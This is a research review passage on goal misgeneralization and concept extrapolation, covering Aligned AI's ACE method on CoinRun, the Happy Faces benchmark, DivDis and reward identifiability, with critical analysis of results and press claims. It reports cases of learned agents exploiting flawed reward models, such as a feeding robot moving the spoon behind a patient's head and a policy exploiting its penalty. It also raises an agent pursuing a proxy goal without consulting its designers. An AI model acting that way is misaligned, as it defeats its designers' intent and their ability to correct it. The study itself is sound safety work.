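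A category theorist found a more specific gap in this work. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022) accepts that the translations make sense when two models are compatible, for instance when one adds features to the other. The gap appears when the models disagree about how the world works, as Newton's physics and relativity do. Armstrong offers several conditions that a translation might satisfy in these cases, but none covers even an ordinary update of beliefs on new evidence. Until someone specifies which translations count, there is very little to prove. The theorist still hopes that a repaired version could yield guarantees that a given way of updating a model is safe, or proofs that it cannot be.

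### Which features come apart

Armstrong credits one of his insights to practical work on image classification. He explains it with double MNIST, a task in which each image shows one handwritten digit above another. In training, a zero above a zero is labelled "zero" and a one above a one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But any piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero, is also enough to classify the images. The images contain hundreds of usable features, and the labels fit all of them equally well.

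The unlabelled images narrow these down. If many of them show a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features matter. Features that always agree in the new data don't need to be separated, because hypotheses based on either one make the same predictions there. Lee and colleagues had used the same principle in DivDis.

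Suppose each image shows one digit above another, and each digit is a zero or a one. There are four kinds of image, and the training labels cover only the two in which the digits match. Each of the other two kinds could be labeled "zero" or "one", which leaves four hypotheses: follow the top digit, follow the bottom digit, answer "zero" if either digit is a zero, or answer "zero" only if both are. If the left and right halves of each digit can separately come from a zero or a one, there are 16 kinds of image. The labels still cover two, so 2^14 = 16,384 hypotheses remain. New data can therefore reduce hundreds of features to two, but it can also add thousands of hypotheses, most of which no person would consider. Armstrong says that settling on two hypotheses in the faces example is a human judgement about which features are important.

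He adds that an AI's world model can serve as the unlabelled data. If an agent can predict a situation in which two features separate, it does not need to have encountered that situation. This would be valuable for safety, since the agent could find out before acting that its goal was ambiguous. The image experiments did not test this, because the ambiguous pictures were supplied in advance.

### The Happy Faces benchmark

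In 2022, Aligned AI turned the example of the faces into a public test, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In a set of labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always carry "SAD". A second set contains all four combinations of face and word, with no labels to show which combination each image has. From these two sets, an algorithm must produce one classifier for the expression and another for the text. A validation set with equal numbers of the four combinations measures how well the classifiers work, and Aligned AI kept back a similar test set.

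The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the percentage of unlabelled images in which the face and the word conflict. The fewer such images an algorithm needs, the better. There are two scores:

- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90 percent of the images right
- the average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30 percent, scaled so that a perfect algorithm gets 1.

An algorithm can reach an average accuracy of 0.75 without separating the features. If both of its classifiers use the text, for example, one is right every time and the other is right half the time. Only accuracy above 0.75 is evidence that the algorithm has separated the features.

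Aligned AI compared DivDis with two versions of its own method. Its method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 percent. The best average over the 0 to 30 percent range was 0.903, about three-fifths of the way from 0.75 to a perfect 1. DivDis worked best at a mix rate of around 50 percent, as the cow and camel calculation suggests, but a mix rate of 10 percent is probably more realistic. The result is promising, but the company was testing its own method, which it had not yet published, on a benchmark it had designed.

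A reader of the announcement questioned whether the benchmark measures extrapolation. One could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters by appearance and use the labelled images to identify the two familiar clusters. Suppose the other two are smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling faces with "HAPPY". Grouping the smiling "SAD" faces with the happy training images gives the expression classifier, and grouping the unsmiling "HAPPY" faces with them instead gives the text classifier. This method needs no concept of a goal, and it works because the designers have already said there are exactly two features to find. The reader added that a poor score for this method might suggest that preparing for every possible split requires more than two classifiers.

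Another comment pointed out that a contestant could crop the images and train one classifier on the face and the other on the text. Aligned AI considered that cheating because it relies on a person knowing the features in advance. The first reader replied that a buyer of a safety product would want that kind of knowledge built in. Aligned AI agreed that companies should use engineers who know the product, and said the benchmark stood for a tool that would help them when features splintered unexpectedly.

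In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman applied the company's method to an old and probably invented story about a military tank detector that had learned to detect the weather instead. They trained a network on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it learned to classify them by brightness. Given unlabelled pictures in which tanks and brightness were less strongly linked, their algorithm produced a second classifier that picked out tanks. A person could tell which classifier was right from the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most. The demonstration ranks sets of 30 pictures and reports no accuracy figures. When a reader asked how the method worked, the reply referred to a forthcoming paper.

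Armstrong does not argue that success on pictures would carry over to a powerful AI. He told Filan that he would trust such a method only if experiments like these led to a theory solid enough on its own.

### Filan's objections

Filan doubted that an AI could extrapolate at all unless someone first ruled out absurd hypotheses. His example was the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions. It grows almost every day, so agents keep encountering lengths that none has seen before. Any goal, such as having a high bank balance, can be extended in two ways that both fit all the evidence so far. One stays the same as the blockchain grows, and the other reverses once the blockchain reaches some future length.

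The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle about ordinary learning. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".

Armstrong agreed that concepts splinter all the time and that the number of possible extrapolations is huge and growing. But he wants only one that people could accept and survive, and he does not think the number of those is growing. For the rest, he suggested combining the candidates conservatively, so that the AI looks for outcomes that do reasonably well under all of them. Filan replied that this fails when one candidate is the exact opposite of another, because no outcome does well under both. Armstrong conceded this, and said that a goal of making paperclips combines easily with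 human flourishing but a goal of causing extreme suffering does not.

His main answer was that a real reversal should show up somehow in a person's preferences or behaviour. Someone who wanted a low balance after a certain date might talk about cashing out, or say that money is evil. If nothing relevant has changed except the date, the AI should ignore the reversed hypothesis, just as scientists ignore "grue".

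Filan then asked how this would work in a program. If an AI averages "I value this" and "I value the opposite", the result is zero and it stops caring. Armstrong answered that odd hypotheses cancel each other, because for each one that reverses a value, another doubles it. The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose the unchanged goal has a value of 1, the reversed goal −1 and the doubled goal 2, and the two odd goals each have probability p. The average is (1 − 2p) − p + 2p = 1 − p, which is always positive, so the AI keeps pursuing the original goal. Without the doubled goal, the unchanged goal has probability 1 − p and the average is 1 − 2p, which falls to zero when the reversed goal is as likely as the unchanged one. The AI's protection therefore comes from giving odd hypotheses low probabilities before it sees any evidence.

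A cautious AI that judges each action by its worst result under any remaining hypothesis is more vulnerable to unlikely hypotheses than an AI that averages the results. A reversed goal with a probability of one in a million can stop the cautious AI from acting, so it has to discard that hypothesis completely.

The problem also arises in practice with the image methods. Pagliardini and colleagues warned about a network that reverses its answers on dark photographs, which is a "grue" hypothesis. DivDis penalizes a second head that always reverses the first head's answers, but not one that starts reversing them halfway through the data. Suppose each half of a month's unlabelled photographs shows equal numbers of cows and camels, and the second head copies the first until the middle of the month and then reverses. The heads agree on half of the photographs and their mutual information is 0, the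 ideal score. Only the network's inductive bias makes such a head unlikely.

The rule of ignoring changes that leave no trace gives the right answer for the blockchain, but it can fail for another new feature Filan mentioned, a world in which something has switched off everyone's consciousness. Training data from ordinary life contain no unconscious people who behave normally, so the reward record doesn't show that anyone cares about the difference. An AI that applied the rule to that record alone would ignore the loss of consciousness too.

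The rule can separate the two cases only if the evidence includes what people say about their values and why they hold them, as Armstrong intends. He wants the AI to use people's meta-preferences, their preferences about what their preferences should be, and he notes that most people would say no if asked whether they wanted their values to reverse when the blockchain got longer. He also acknowledges that no amount of observation reveals people's values without assumptions about how their statements relate to what they value. Designers would have to supply those assumptions, and he is willing to add a rule against random reversals by hand and test whether it works.

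Goodman's puzzle makes even that rule hard to write. Someone who described the world in terms of "grue" would say that an emerald changes if it stays green. Whether a goal has reversed therefore depends on the features used to describe it, and a network's learned features may not be the ones a person would choose.

Armstrong compares this to the problem of induction, which does not stop people from learning about the physical world. The comparison is fair, but people who wrongly predict an emerald's color eventually see the stone and can correct their prediction. An agent with the wrong reward hypothesis may get no such correction, because the new situations come without rewards.

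## What changes when the hypotheses are about rewards instead of labels?

A simple reward function is a classifier. In CoinRun it sorts states into those where the agent takes the coin and those where it does not, so rewarded and unrewarded states from training can serve as labelled examples, like the photographs of cows and camels. A coin head and a wall head would both fit these examples, and the DivDis loss could still make the heads disagree.

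The classifier was given its unlabelled photographs of cows in the desert, but an agent has to gather its own unlabelled data by exploring. Once someone has picked the right head, the classifier is finished, while an agent still needs a policy that earns the chosen reward. Rewards are also much rarer in an agent's data than cows are in the photographs, which weakens the pressure on the heads to differ.

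### A pipeline for reward hypotheses

A method of this kind could work in five steps.

1. Train an agent on the ordinary levels and store the states it visits, each labelled with the reward it brought.
2. Let the agent explore new levels where it receives no reward, and store those states without labels.
3. Train a reward model with several heads that all predict the stored rewards but differ on the unlabelled states.
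4. Choose a head, for instance by showing a person a state that each head scores highly, or keep several heads and act cautiously.
5. Let the chosen head supply the rewards in the new levels, and train the policy again on them.

Armstrong and colleagues roughly followed these steps when they applied ACE to CoinRun. They wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied diversification to reinforcement learning. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues still listed as future work a method that would treat the true goal as underspecified in the rare levels where different goals require different behavior.

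Exploration determines which hypotheses the heads can separate. An agent that runs right and jumps over most coins will store many frames of itself at the end wall without a coin, but few of itself touching a coin in mid-level. One possible remedy is to give the agent a bonus for visiting states where its reward models disagree, as *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) does with an ensemble. But this finds only disagreements that already exist. If every model had learned to reward the wall, none would give a coin in mid-level a high score, and the bonus there would be close to zero.

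Reward models that differ only in their starting values may well agree, as the image classifiers did. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averaged the outputs of 5 and then 20 such models and found no benefit. This is only indirect evidence, since averaging would hide any disagreement.

The designer also has to keep information about the reward from leaking into the exploration data. Taking the coin ends a CoinRun level, so a record of when each level ended would reveal that something important happened mid-level.

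### When rewards are rare

A CoinRun episode has at most one rewarded step because taking the coin ends the level. In a successful run of 100 steps, for example, 1 percent of the frames have a reward.

The figures that follow are a worked illustration, not experimental results. Suppose two heads make identical, fully confident predictions, and each predicts a reward in a share p of the unlabelled frames. Their mutual information is

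−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The penalty for two identical heads is 0.693 when p = 0.5, the value for balanced cows and camels. When p = 0.01 it is 0.046 + 0.010 = 0.056, the maximum for any pair of heads that predict rewards this rarely. When p = 0.001 it is only 0.008, so there is little pressure on the heads to differ.

The KL term, which stops a head from giving every frame the same label, also weakens. If the designer expects rewards in 1 percent of frames, a head that never predicts one has a KL penalty of only −ln 0.99 = 0.010. Such a head can be a reasonable hypothesis. For example, "reward only when the coin is next to the end wall" fits every training level and predicts no reward in a new level where the coin is elsewhere.

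Suppose one head has learned to predict reward at the wall. The agent is at the wall in 1 percent of the new frames and touches a coin in another 1 percent. The table shows the sum of the mutual information and the KL term for a second head, with both weights set to 1.

| Second head | Balanced labels | Rewards in 1% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first head | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Gives every new example the same label | 0.693 | 0.010 |
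| Learns the other feature (animal, or coin) | 0 | 0.0001 |

The coin head still has the lowest penalty, but its advantage over a head that predicts no reward has shrunk from 0.693 to 0.010. Training also estimates these quantities from small batches. In a batch of 100 frames, a head predicts one reward on average, but in 37 percent of batches it predicts none, and then even two identical wall heads have zero mutual information. Raising the weight on the diversity term twelvefold would restore its average size but also magnify this noise.

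The coin head and the wall head agree on 98 percent of these frames, because neither predicts a reward while the agent is running. Benoit and colleagues would call this a spurious ratio of 0.98, which is close to 1, where the data contain no disagreements for diversification to use. D-BAT would do no better, because it would push the second head to predict a reward on almost every frame where the first does not.

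Resampling would help. Suppose the agent stores 10,000 frames, including 100 at coins and 100 at the wall, and the designer keeps those 200 and 200 of the rest. Each head then predicts a reward in a quarter of the frames. Two identical heads now have a mutual information of 0.562, compared with 0.085 for the coin head and the wall head. A head that never predicts a reward has a KL penalty of 0.288, so the coin and wall heads again have a clearly lower loss than either alternative.

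It is hard to know which frames to keep. An ordinary reward model that has learned to reward reaching the wall would select the wall frames and miss the coin frames. A designer could keep every frame in which the agent touches an object, but that rule relies on knowledge of the game. For a less familiar task, finding the informative frames may be nearly as hard as finding the right features.

### What no amount of data can settle

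Several reward functions can fit even unlimited data of a given kind, which makes the true reward only partially identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains with each kind of data.

We can model a kind of data as a function f of the reward function. If f(R) = f(R′) for two rewards R and R′, both would produce exactly the same data, so that data can't distinguish them. We can model the intended use of the reward, such as computing the best policy, as another function g. The ambiguity does no harm to that use if f(R) = f(R′) always implies g(R) = g(R′).

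An agent walks from cell A to cell B and then to cell C, where the coin ends the episode. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. One reward function gives 1 for entering C and 0 for every other step. Another gives 0.45 for the step from A to B, 0.5 for the step from B to C, and −0.5 for going back from B to A. The direct route earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the first function and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 under the second. Every other route from A also earns the same total under both functions, so a learner that sees only totals cannot tell them apart. It doesn't need to, because both functions rank all routes in the same way. The second function is the first with potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount, 0.9, and Φ assigns a number to each state, 0.5 to B and 0 to the others.

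| Data, in unlimited supply | Reward functions the data cannot separate |
|---|---|
| Total reward of each episode | Those that differ by shaping with Φ = 0 at every start, or on steps no episode can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | The same, but Φ may have any one value shared by all starts |
| Exact comparisons of whole episodes | At least all of those, and positive multiples |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of behaviour | Those that differ only on impossible steps |
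| An optimal agent's choices in every state | All that make the same actions optimal |

Noisy comparisons can carry more information than exact ones. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, a person makes more mistakes when two episodes are close in value. The person picks the better episode 73 percent of the time if it is better by 1 unit, and 88 percent if it is better by 2 units. The rate of mistakes therefore shows how much better one episode is, whereas exact comparisons show only which is better. This works only if real people make mistakes in exactly this pattern and the learner sees each pair many times.

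Knowing the order of rewards may not be enough to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two reward functions rank three outcomes in the same order, but one assigns them rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 and the other 0, 1 and 10. An agent can choose either the middle outcome for certain or a gamble with a 50% chance of each of the other two. It should choose the certain outcome under the first function, where the gamble's expected reward is 0.75, and the gamble under the second, where it is 5.

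Apart from this case, most kinds of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment that produced them, but not once the environment changes. A CoinRun agent sees the reward at each step, which rules out shaping, but the training levels contain no step on which it touches a coin far from the wall. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" differ only on such steps. Comparisons of fragments do better in the table because a fragment can start anywhere, including in states that ordinary episodes never reach. This is a good reason for the pipeline to show a person unusual states.

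A learned reward function can also go wrong in a new environment that has no new states. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 either way. A reward of 11 for X and −9 for Y has the same average, so an expert's choices cannot distinguish it from the true one. If the action always leads to X in the new environment, the wrong function overvalues it by 10. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that where the probabilities of the next state have changed, data that depend only on each action's expected value put no limit on the expected reward a learned function might assign. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state the agent arrives in.

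In *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021), Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof conclude that if a robot will bake cakes only in the kitchen where it learned, any reward that produces the right behaviour there will do. If it will work in another kitchen, the set of hypotheses has to contain the true reward, not merely one that leads to the same behaviour in the first kitchen. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related proof that training may result in goal misgeneralization when two goals have the same optimal policies in the training environment. So the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues find harmless in one environment can cause harm in another.

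Combining different kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity, but only if each kind settles something the others leave open. Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds leave similar gaps within a single environment, and suggest that data from several environments might help more. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) combine comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops to learn one distribution over reward functions. They report that the resulting policies cope better with changes in the environment than policies learned from any single kind of feedback. But their model stores a separate average and spread for each state and action, so it can represent doubt about the coin and doubt about the wall. It apparently can't represent the hypothesis that exactly one of them matters, as separate heads would.

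### From a reward model to behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) shows that a reward model can pass every test on stored data and still train a bad policy. Causal confusion means that a model relies on features that merely accompany the ones that matter. The researchers trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of simulated robot runs, using a known true reward to determine which run was preferred. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

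| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. These policies scored higher on the learned rewards than policies trained on the true reward did, which shows that the policy training had worked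 and the error was in the reward model.

Tien and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, in which the true reward is present throughout training. The pipeline is exposed to both failures, because the agent's original reward is correct but ambiguous, and the chosen head is a learned reward that the new policy will try to maximize. A head that is correct on every explored frame may still give far too high a score to frames that only the retrained policy reaches.

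The obvious fixes had mixed success. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching task but did little for feeding, because the misleading feature there was also relevant. Larger reward models did not reliably help. When the researchers penalized the policy for straying from the data, it exploited the penalty and did even worse. They tried collecting new comparisons during training only in a preliminary experiment. For the pipeline, this suggests repeating the exploration and the choice of head after retraining, which would require more human feedback than a single answer.

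Later work on this problem maintains a range of possible reward models. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks with misleading clues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Since good runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, a reward model can learn to reward calm water. The paper's method, IMPEC, trains a network with a probability distribution over its weights. A person ranks the run whose position in the ranking would give the most information about those weights, and IMPEC derives further comparisons from the ranking.

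On a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC's average return was 17.65, versus 8.70 for ordinary preference learning. The averages depended mainly on how many of the five training runs produced an agent that had learned the misleading clue. All methods did poorly on a task where the agent had to find the right door. Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong", with p-values of up to 0.1. In the tasks that changed between training and testing, a tenth of the training cases also broke the misleading pattern, so there were informative cases to ask about, unlike in a fully ambiguous CoinRun record.

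IMPEC covers the choosing step well, but neither it nor MAVRL has a term that makes reward hypotheses differ on unlabelled states. If all the plausible weights lead a network to reward calm water, asking good questions about them will not produce a hypothesis that does not reward it.

### Diverse policies are not diverse goals

Reinforcement learning had a method for training diverse solutions before DivDis, but the solutions were policies. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a walker who knows several paths through a forest and can take another if the shortest is blocked. Its method, SMERL, trains a single network that can follow several policies. At the start of each episode, SMERL draws a number z that selects one of them.

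A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the states the agent visits. The agent earns a bonus of

ln q(z | s) − ln p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct z in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. With five equally likely policies, a state that gives the policy away completely earns ln 5 = 1.61, and a state that all five visit equally often earns 0. The agent receives the bonus only if its total reward is within a set distance ε of the best known. Every policy therefore has to solve the training task, much as every head in DivDis has to fit the labels.

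Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL's five policies on three simulated robots after adding an obstacle, pushing on a joint or switching off some motors. They ran each policy once in the changed environment and kept the one with the highest reward. SMERL was at least as robust as a standard algorithm with one policy or with five, though all the methods failed when the changes were large. The best policy also changed with the conditions. For one robot, the policy that scored best with no push (−72.3) was second worst under a push of 300 units (−424.1), while another policy scored −222.7 under the same push.

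This diversity concerns how a policy reaches a goal, not which goal it pursues. In the original CoinRun levels, a policy that seeks the coin and one that seeks the wall can take exactly the same path. The discriminator could not distinguish them, so SMERL would give no bonus for having both, though it would reward having a high route and a low route to the same place.

SMERL also chooses its policy by comparing rewards in the new environment, and the pipeline assumes those rewards are missing. A person could instead watch the five runs and choose one, but that would help only if one of the policies happened to go for the coin. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by how well the reward matches what the designer wants.

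*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two kinds of diversity by replacing the single reward with a distribution over several reward functions, so that diverse behaviour follows from uncertainty about the reward. One experiment trains a model on mathematics problems with four reward functions that give higher scores to answers of different lengths. This addresses how to turn several reward hypotheses into behaviour, but in these experiments the designers wrote the hypotheses themselves.

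*PB²* (2025) works in the other direction, using diverse policies to learn a reward. It trains a population of policies whose behaviour a discriminator can tell apart, so that a person compares clearly different runs. Such a population could also explore new levels for the pipeline, since several distinct policies should reach more kinds of state than one. But the method also favours behaviour that matches the preferences it has learned so far. If those preferences already favoured reaching the wall, the population might find many ways of getting there but rarely stop to collect a coin.

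## Did the ACE agent solve CoinRun?

The ACE agent only partly solved CoinRun. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues reported that an agent using ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), Aligned AI's method, took the coin in 71.70 percent of levels where the coin could be anywhere, compared with 59.13 percent for an agent with ordinary training. This is a clear improvement from very little extra information, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Aligned AI did not publish the algorithm.

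### The experiment

Armstrong and colleagues first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, as Koch and colleagues had. The coin was always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places and stopped giving rewards.

ACE explored only the first 50 steps of 50 of the altered levels, so it saw at most 2,500 frames. Taking the coin ends a level, so the agent took a coin in at most 50 of those frames, or 2 percent. From these frames and the rewarded training data, ACE produced two reward hypotheses, one giving a high reward for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin.

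A person then looked at two images, one that scored highly under each hypothesis, and chose the one that deserved the reward. This choice between two images provided one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps, 0.05 percent of its original training, using rewards from the chosen hypothesis.

A variant called prudent ACE received no human answer and tried to achieve both objectives. Armstrong and colleagues also included a baseline that chose at random between moving right and jumping right. They tested every agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

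| Agent | Levels in which it took the coin | Points above baseline | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random right-moving baseline | 55.50% | 0 | 0% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 8% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 | 22% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 | 36% |

The baseline's score is surprisingly high, presumably because the coin often lies where anything moving right will bump into it. After 200 million training steps, the standard agent did only slightly better, which fits the earlier finding that such agents collect coins mostly by accident.

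### How large was the improvement?

Armstrong and colleagues describe the gain as more than four-fold because the ACE agent beat the baseline by 16.20 points and the standard agent beat it by 3.63, a ratio of 4.5. The ratio is correct, but it is large mainly because the standard agent scored so close to the baseline. If the baseline had been 50 percent, the same two agents would have been 21.70 and 9.13 points above it, a 2.4-fold gain. With a baseline of 58 percent, the gain would have been 12-fold.

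The last column of the table instead gives the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that each agent closed. The gap was 44.5 points, and the ACE agent closed about 36 percent of it, compared with 22 percent for prudent ACE and 8 percent for the standard agent. The standard agent missed the coin in 40.87 percent of levels and the ACE agent in 28.30 percent, so ACE removed about three in ten of the standard agent's failures.

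A perfect score may be too strict a standard, since some levels could be too hard for any agent of this kind. The natural ceiling would be the score of an agent trained with the true reward on levels with randomly placed coins, but Armstrong and colleagues report no such agent. ACE would have covered 66 percent of the distance between the baseline and the ceiling if that agent had scored 80 percent, and 41 percent if it had scored 95 percent.

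### Did the agent get new information about the reward?

Armstrong and colleagues claim that ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment. The agent did explore without rewards, but one version also received a person's choice between two images, which is information about the reward. That version scored 6.28 points more than the prudent version, whose 65.42 percent is therefore the better test of the claim.

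One bit was enough because ACE had already reduced the possibilities to two. But a single image is weak evidence of what a hypothesis rewards. If a hypothesis gives a high score to a frame in which the character touches a coin on a high platform, the person will choose that frame because of the coin, but the hypothesis might be rewarding the platform. Showing several high-scoring frames from different levels would make such mistakes easier to catch.

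Armstrong wrote that the agent gets no explicit or implicit reward information in the altered levels. It gets no implicit information only if the algorithm did not see which levels ended early. Cutting off every visit after 50 steps would hide this only when the agent had not reached the coin by then. The team may well have dealt with this, but no one outside the company can check without the code.

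Still, ACE used impressively little data. When Koch and colleagues placed coins at random in some of the training levels, the smallest share they tried was 2 percent, or 2,000 levels with rewards. ACE used 50 levels without rewards and one answer. The two experiments measured success differently, so we can't tell from them which approach works better. But unrewarded levels are much easier to collect, and a designer can collect them after the original training is over.

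### Missing comparisons

With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels would change a score by only about 0.2 points. The ACE agent and the standard agent differ by 12.57 points, so the choice of levels can't explain the gap between these two trained agents.

Armstrong and colleagues report no spread across training runs, so we can't rule out luck in training. As in the grid tasks of Chen and colleagues, ACE might find the coin hypothesis in every run or only in some, and we can't tell which from one score per method.

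The comparison with the standard agent is also uneven, because only the ACE agent had extra training in the altered levels. The standard agent had never seen a coin in the middle of a level, and unfamiliar images can confuse a policy without changing its goal. Some of ACE's gain may therefore come from practice. A good control would be a standard agent trained for the same 100,000 steps in the altered levels with a reward for reaching the end, so that it gets used to the new levels but keeps the old goal.

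Extra training is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The ACE agent scored 6.28 points more than prudent ACE, and if both had the same amount of extra training, this difference must come from the rewards they trained on. The other half of the gain, prudent ACE's 6.29-point lead over the standard agent, could come from extra training, the coin hypothesis or both.

### The agent that turned back

The agents' behaviour provides evidence about their goals that the scores cannot. Armstrong describes a short level in which both agents jump over the coin and continue right. The standard agent then jumps up and down against the wall indefinitely, while the ACE agent turns round, jumps back and takes the coin. This is the strongest sign that ACE changed what the agent pursued. Practice might make an agent better at running right, but it wouldn't make the agent turn left if its only goal was to go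 right.

The clip is one example that the company chose. Much stronger evidence would be a count of how often the agent turned back for a coin it had passed across all 50,000 test levels. In the clip, the ACE agent jumped over the coin the first time. It may have misjudged the jump, or it may have kept some of its old habit of running right.

In another level, the coin is at an edge with monsters behind it. The ACE agent goes straight for the coin, while the standard agent stays at the left. Armstrong's explanation is that the standard agent is too "afraid" of the monsters to move, since it thinks it has to get past them. That is plausible, but because the standard agent doesn't reach the right-hand end either, Koch and colleagues would count this as a failure of capability, which practice alone might have fixed.

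The success rates count all failures alike, whether the ACE agent died on the way to the coin, got stuck, or ran past it to the wall. Only running past the coin would show that the agent was still pursuing its old goal. ACE would have nearly solved goal misgeneralization if most of the remaining failures were deaths, which reflect a lack of skill, but it would have solved much less than the success rate suggests if most were runs to the wall.

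Armstrong says only that it is plausible that methods for generalizing goals in small problems will extend to more dangerous environments. He adds that even in small problems, agents will have to choose among possible extrapolations and become prudent when necessary. They will also have to avoid editing away the part of themselves that generalizes their goals. CoinRun tests the choice between two extrapolations and, in the prudent version, a simple kind of caution. Its agent cannot edit itself, so CoinRun offers no evidence about that danger.

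### What the company and the press said

The broadest claims appear in Aligned AI's press release *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*. It presents ACE as the first AI to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark and says the agent worked out that it should go for the coin "just as a human would". Rebecca Gorman, the company's chief executive, called the result a seismic shift for countless industries and predicted self-driving cars that could travel from San Francisco to Phoenix on streets they had never seen.

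The release omits success rates and the fact that a person chose between the hypotheses. "Surpass" is also hard to interpret, because the benchmark has no pass mark. The comparison with a human is misleading too. Someone who had only seen coins next to the end wall would probably go for a coin in the middle of a level, but mainly because they already know what coins are for in video games, which they could not learn from the reward record alone.

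Kahn (2023) was more careful in his Fortune article, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*. He reported scores of 59 and 72 percent and wrote that the advance could overcome a common problem "if it holds up in real-world testing". But he called the standard agent the previous best AI software, although it had no defence against goal misgeneralization. He also described the baseline as performing random actions, when it always moves right, which is why it does so well.

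A more important difference between Kahn's explanation of the method and the experiment is how the hypothesis is chosen. Kahn wrote that ACE forms two hypotheses and then tests which one better accounts for the new data. But the new data contain no rewards, so they fit both hypotheses equally well. They can show that the coin is no longer always at the wall, but not which of the two the designer wanted. In the experiment, a person specified that.

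Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half the 50 examples that ACE used. The company was aiming for "zero shot" learning, in which the system works out the right objective the first time it meets unfamiliar data. To show why this matters, Kahn cited the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. According to Kahn, the car's training data showed pedestrians only at crosswalks, so it had learned to detect crosswalks instead of pedestrians. A car in that position has no time to explore 50 similar situations or ask a person. It could still brake, but only if it already had a hypothesis that classed the woman as a pedestrian.

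Kahn also reported that Aligned AI had raised $730,000 from angel investors at a $24 million valuation, and that Gorman said a patent on ACE was pending. The London Futurists podcast later interviewed Gorman about the CoinRun result and two of the company's other tools, faAIr and EquitAI, which measure and reduce gender bias in language models.

Some readers with an interest in AI safety were less sure that the result mattered. One argued that any AI able to do scientific research would notice that the coin and the wall were no longer in the same place, give both hypotheses similar probabilities, and then experiment or ask. The reader thought an AI that could not do this would be unable to improve itself and so would be much less dangerous. The reader may be right that such an AI would notice the ambiguity, but assumes that it already cares about pursuing the goal its designers intended.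 An agent that has learned to want the wall could notice that its designers might have meant the coin and still have no reason to ask them.

### From CoinRun back to classifiers

When Armstrong announced the result, he wrote that the algorithm and several demonstrations would soon be available for testing. He described ACE as a general method for any kind of model, in both classification and reinforcement learning. He also described an image task in which every smiling face in the labelled data had a red bar below it and every frowning face had a blue one. ACE separated the expression from the colour, although colour is much easier for a network to learn.

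Two years later, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account of the method. It presents ACE as a way of training classifiers and describes it as patent pending. The main difference from DivDis is that the designer sets a lower bound on the mix rate. ACE then encourages confident disagreement on that share of the unlabelled examples without requiring it on the rest.

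This would suit rare rewards. In the earlier example, the coin head and the wall head disagreed on only 2 percent of the frames. In a batch of 100 frames, a lower bound of 2 percent would require disagreement on just two, but a bound of 10 percent would force the heads to disagree on eight more for reasons unrelated to the coin or the wall.

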